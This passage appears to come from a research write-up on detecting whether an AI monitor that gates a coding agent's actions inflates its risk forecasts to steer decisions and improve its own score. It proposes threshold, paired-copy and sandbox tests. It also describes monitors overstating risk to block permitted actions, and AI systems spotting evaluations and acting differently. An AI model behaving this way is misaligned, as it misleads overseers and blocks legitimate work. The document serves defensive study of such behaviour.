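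Bunching can also have causes other than steering, since ordinary training in small steps and Perdomo's randomised forecaster can both keep forecasts close to a hard threshold. Moving the threshold is a stronger test, because the risk of executing an action doesn't depend on where the developer sets it. If the developer tells the monitor that the threshold is now 0.20, and its executed-branch forecasts for the same actions rise from 0.11 to 0.21, the monitor is fitting its forecasts to the threshold. A monitor that learned the old threshold in training might change its forecasts only after further training with the new one.

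The other pattern is that a steering monitor overstates the risk of actions it should allow when the blocked branch is easier to predict, but not when that branch is harder to predict. Cautious monitors also overstate risks, so the developer needs cases where caution and steering lead to different decisions. The table uses a threshold of 0.10 and compares an honest monitor with three others: one that triples every risk to be safe, one that picks whichever branch has less harm, and one that steers for the best Brier loss.

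| Risk if executed | Risk if blocked | Honest | Triples every risk | Minimises harm | Steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Opens | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | Opens | Blocks | Opens | Blocks |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | Opens | Blocks | Opens | Opens |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | Blocks | Blocks | Opens | Opens |

The action in the top row, which has a safe alternative, is the most common kind and the least informative, because all three dishonest monitors block it. The payroll job, which is almost certain to be late if blocked, distinguishes steering from harm prevention. Changing the blocked risk to 0.50 distinguishes steering from a general safety margin.

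To use these comparisons, the developer has to know the true risks. The developer needs about 180 executed cases to show that actions with a forecast of 0.11 have a true risk of 0.05. If 5 per cent of marked actions are released, that requires about 3,600 marked actions. Repeated sandbox runs are easier where the sandbox closely matches the real environment.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Joint Scoring Rules*, where models whose training rewarded steering became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall. Hudson explains that this gap grows because the worse a model's forecast for an option, the more the model gains by steering the decision away from it. Training then discourages corrections that would make that option more likely to be chosen. The equivalent warning sign in a monitor would be accuracy that rises on executed actions but falls on sandbox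 runs of all actions, though missing outcomes could produce the same gap.

### Does the behaviour depend on the loop?

A developer can test whether a monitor raises false alarms because its forecasts affect the outcomes it trains on. The test uses two copies of the monitor, which forecast the same actions, but only the first copy's forecasts control the gate. Both train by reinforcement learning on the same outcomes, so both lack the same information about blocked actions, but only the first can improve its score by getting an action blocked. If the first copy raises more false alarms on a common set of test actions, across several such pairs, its control of the gate during training is the likely cause.

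Disconnecting the gate from a trained monitor is a simpler test, but its results are harder to interpret. The developer runs every action in a sandbox and tells the monitor that nobody will act on its forecasts. If the monitor has been reasoning about how to influence the gate, its false alarms should stop at once. But they will continue if it learned to raise them without that reasoning, so an unchanged forecast doesn't rule out steering.

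Further training with the gate disconnected should gradually remove the habit of steering. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, steering declined once training ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. The change may be slow under reinforcement learning, because reporting 0.11 for an action with a 0.05 risk now lowers the reward by only 0.0036 per action, about an eighth of the 0.028 that the false alarm used to add.

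A third approach is to change which outcome is easy to predict. Suppose two versions of the payroll job each have a 5 per cent chance of being late if they run. If blocked, the first is late 98 per cent of the time, while the second is late only 50 per cent of the time because it has a backup system. An honest monitor forecasts a 5 per cent risk for running either version. The monitor that triples every risk blocks both, and the one that minimises harm lets both run. Only the steering monitor changes its decision. It blocks the first version but lets the second run, because the result of blocking is now harder to predict.

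If a monitor's steering is a habit, the developer would have to train it separately in each version before comparing. If the monitor reasons from a description of the job, the developer can collect pairs of forecasts without waiting for any outcomes. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03, about 70 pairs are enough to detect an average shift of 0.01. The two descriptions in a pair should differ only in what happens after a block. If one also mentioned a backup that protects the executed job, an honest forecast would change too. The shuffles in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* differ from this swap because they exchange outcomes of equal probability.

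Existing toy environments could serve as unit tests for a training method before anyone uses it on a real monitor. Krueger and colleagues kept theirs extremely simple because a learner in a complicated environment might fail to exploit its influence for lack of capacity, training or luck, and a good result would prove little. In their prediction test, the benefit of a bad forecast comes a step later, so for a gate the developer would need to make that benefit immediate.

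Hudson's environment already has an immediate benefit. A developer could reduce its eight actions to two (execute and block), replace the simulated decision-maker with a threshold of 0.10, and train a small language model there using the real monitor's training code. The test needs two controls. A learner rewarded directly for steering should fail, and a learner trained on fixed data should pass. If the first passes, the test isn't sensitive enough. Even a good test clears only the training method, because a finished monitor may have picked up habits from other data.

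### Telling steering from its look-alikes

Drift in the agent is the hardest thing to distinguish from steering, because the monitor may be causing the drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that separates drift caused by predictions from drift with other causes. The detector divides incoming cases into groups, forces one prediction on some groups and the opposite prediction on the rest, and reverses the assignment after a fixed period. If cases of some kind become more or less common depending on the forced prediction, the predictions are causing the change.

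On artificial data, longer periods made detection more reliable. When predictions had no effect, the detector still reported an effect in up to 20 per cent of runs, far above its nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A developer could apply the method to bulk edits with good backups by blocking them in some weeks, allowing them in others and counting how many the agent proposes.

| Cause | Which forecasts are wrong | Effect of making the blocked payroll job harder to predict | What corrects the errors |
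|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Too high where blocking has a predictable result, and sometimes too low where it doesn't | The forecast for executing falls | Cutting the link between forecasts and scored outcomes, then retraining |
| Ordinary miscalibration | Too high or too low, whatever follows a block | None | Recalibration on more outcomes |
| Missing outcomes | Too high for classes of action that the gate always blocks | None | Random releases or sandbox runs |
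| Deliberate caution | Too high by a similar margin everywhere, or wherever blocking reduces harm | None | Different instructions or training targets |
| Drift in the agent | Too high or too low from the time the agent changed | None | Retraining on recent outcomes, including those of released actions |

Several of these causes can act together. When the upgraded agent became safer at bulk edits, drift made the forecast of 0.20 wrong, and missing outcomes prevented its correction. A run of releases would correct the forecast permanently, unless the agent changed again. But if the false alarms returned each time the developer resumed training on gated outcomes, steering would be the better explanation.

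### Where the tests fall short

For very rare harms, a developer may have to study a common minor harm instead, such as an agent changing the wrong file setting, and the results may not apply to the rare harm. An honest forecast of a 0.0001 risk has an expected Brier loss of about 0.0001, so a false alarm could reduce the monitor's loss by very little. A monitor could therefore steer on common harms and forecast rare ones honestly. The pattern could reverse under a different score that rewards accuracy on rare events more heavily.

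If an action is too dangerous ever to release, there will be no real outcome to show whether a forecast of 0.90 was a false alarm. The tests that compare pairs of forecasts still work for such actions because they don't need outcomes. They can show that a forecast depends on something it shouldn't, but not what the correct forecast is.

The agent may change its behaviour because of the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from an earlier experiment with judges to simulate different experimental designs. Judges' responses to the model can depend on how the experimenters assign cases, how often the model recommends action and how often it is right, so each of these can change the measured effect. A coding agent that sees some denied actions run anyway might similarly take later denials less seriously.

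Randomising whole accounts instead of single actions gives each agent a consistent rule, but it requires a larger sample because actions within an account tend to be similar. With 100 actions per account and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number of cases needed per group rises from 2,300 to about 6,900. The monitor's effect on the accounts in the trial may also differ from its effect on the rest. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the sample fulfils the predictions but the wider population defies them.

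Finally, the monitor may behave differently during a test. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Disconnecting the gate is especially vulnerable to this, because telling a monitor that nobody will act on its forecasts strongly hints that it is being tested. Random withholding is much safer because the monitor gives its forecast during ordinary work, before the software randomly chooses which forecasts to withhold, so it can't treat those cases differently.

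The payroll comparison and the unit tests depend on artificial cases, which a capable monitor might recognise. A developer can mix such cases into ordinary traffic, or copy a live job into an obvious test and compare the two forecasts. If the monitor forecasts 0.05 in the test and 0.11 for the same job in live use, its forecasts depend on something other than the job's risk.
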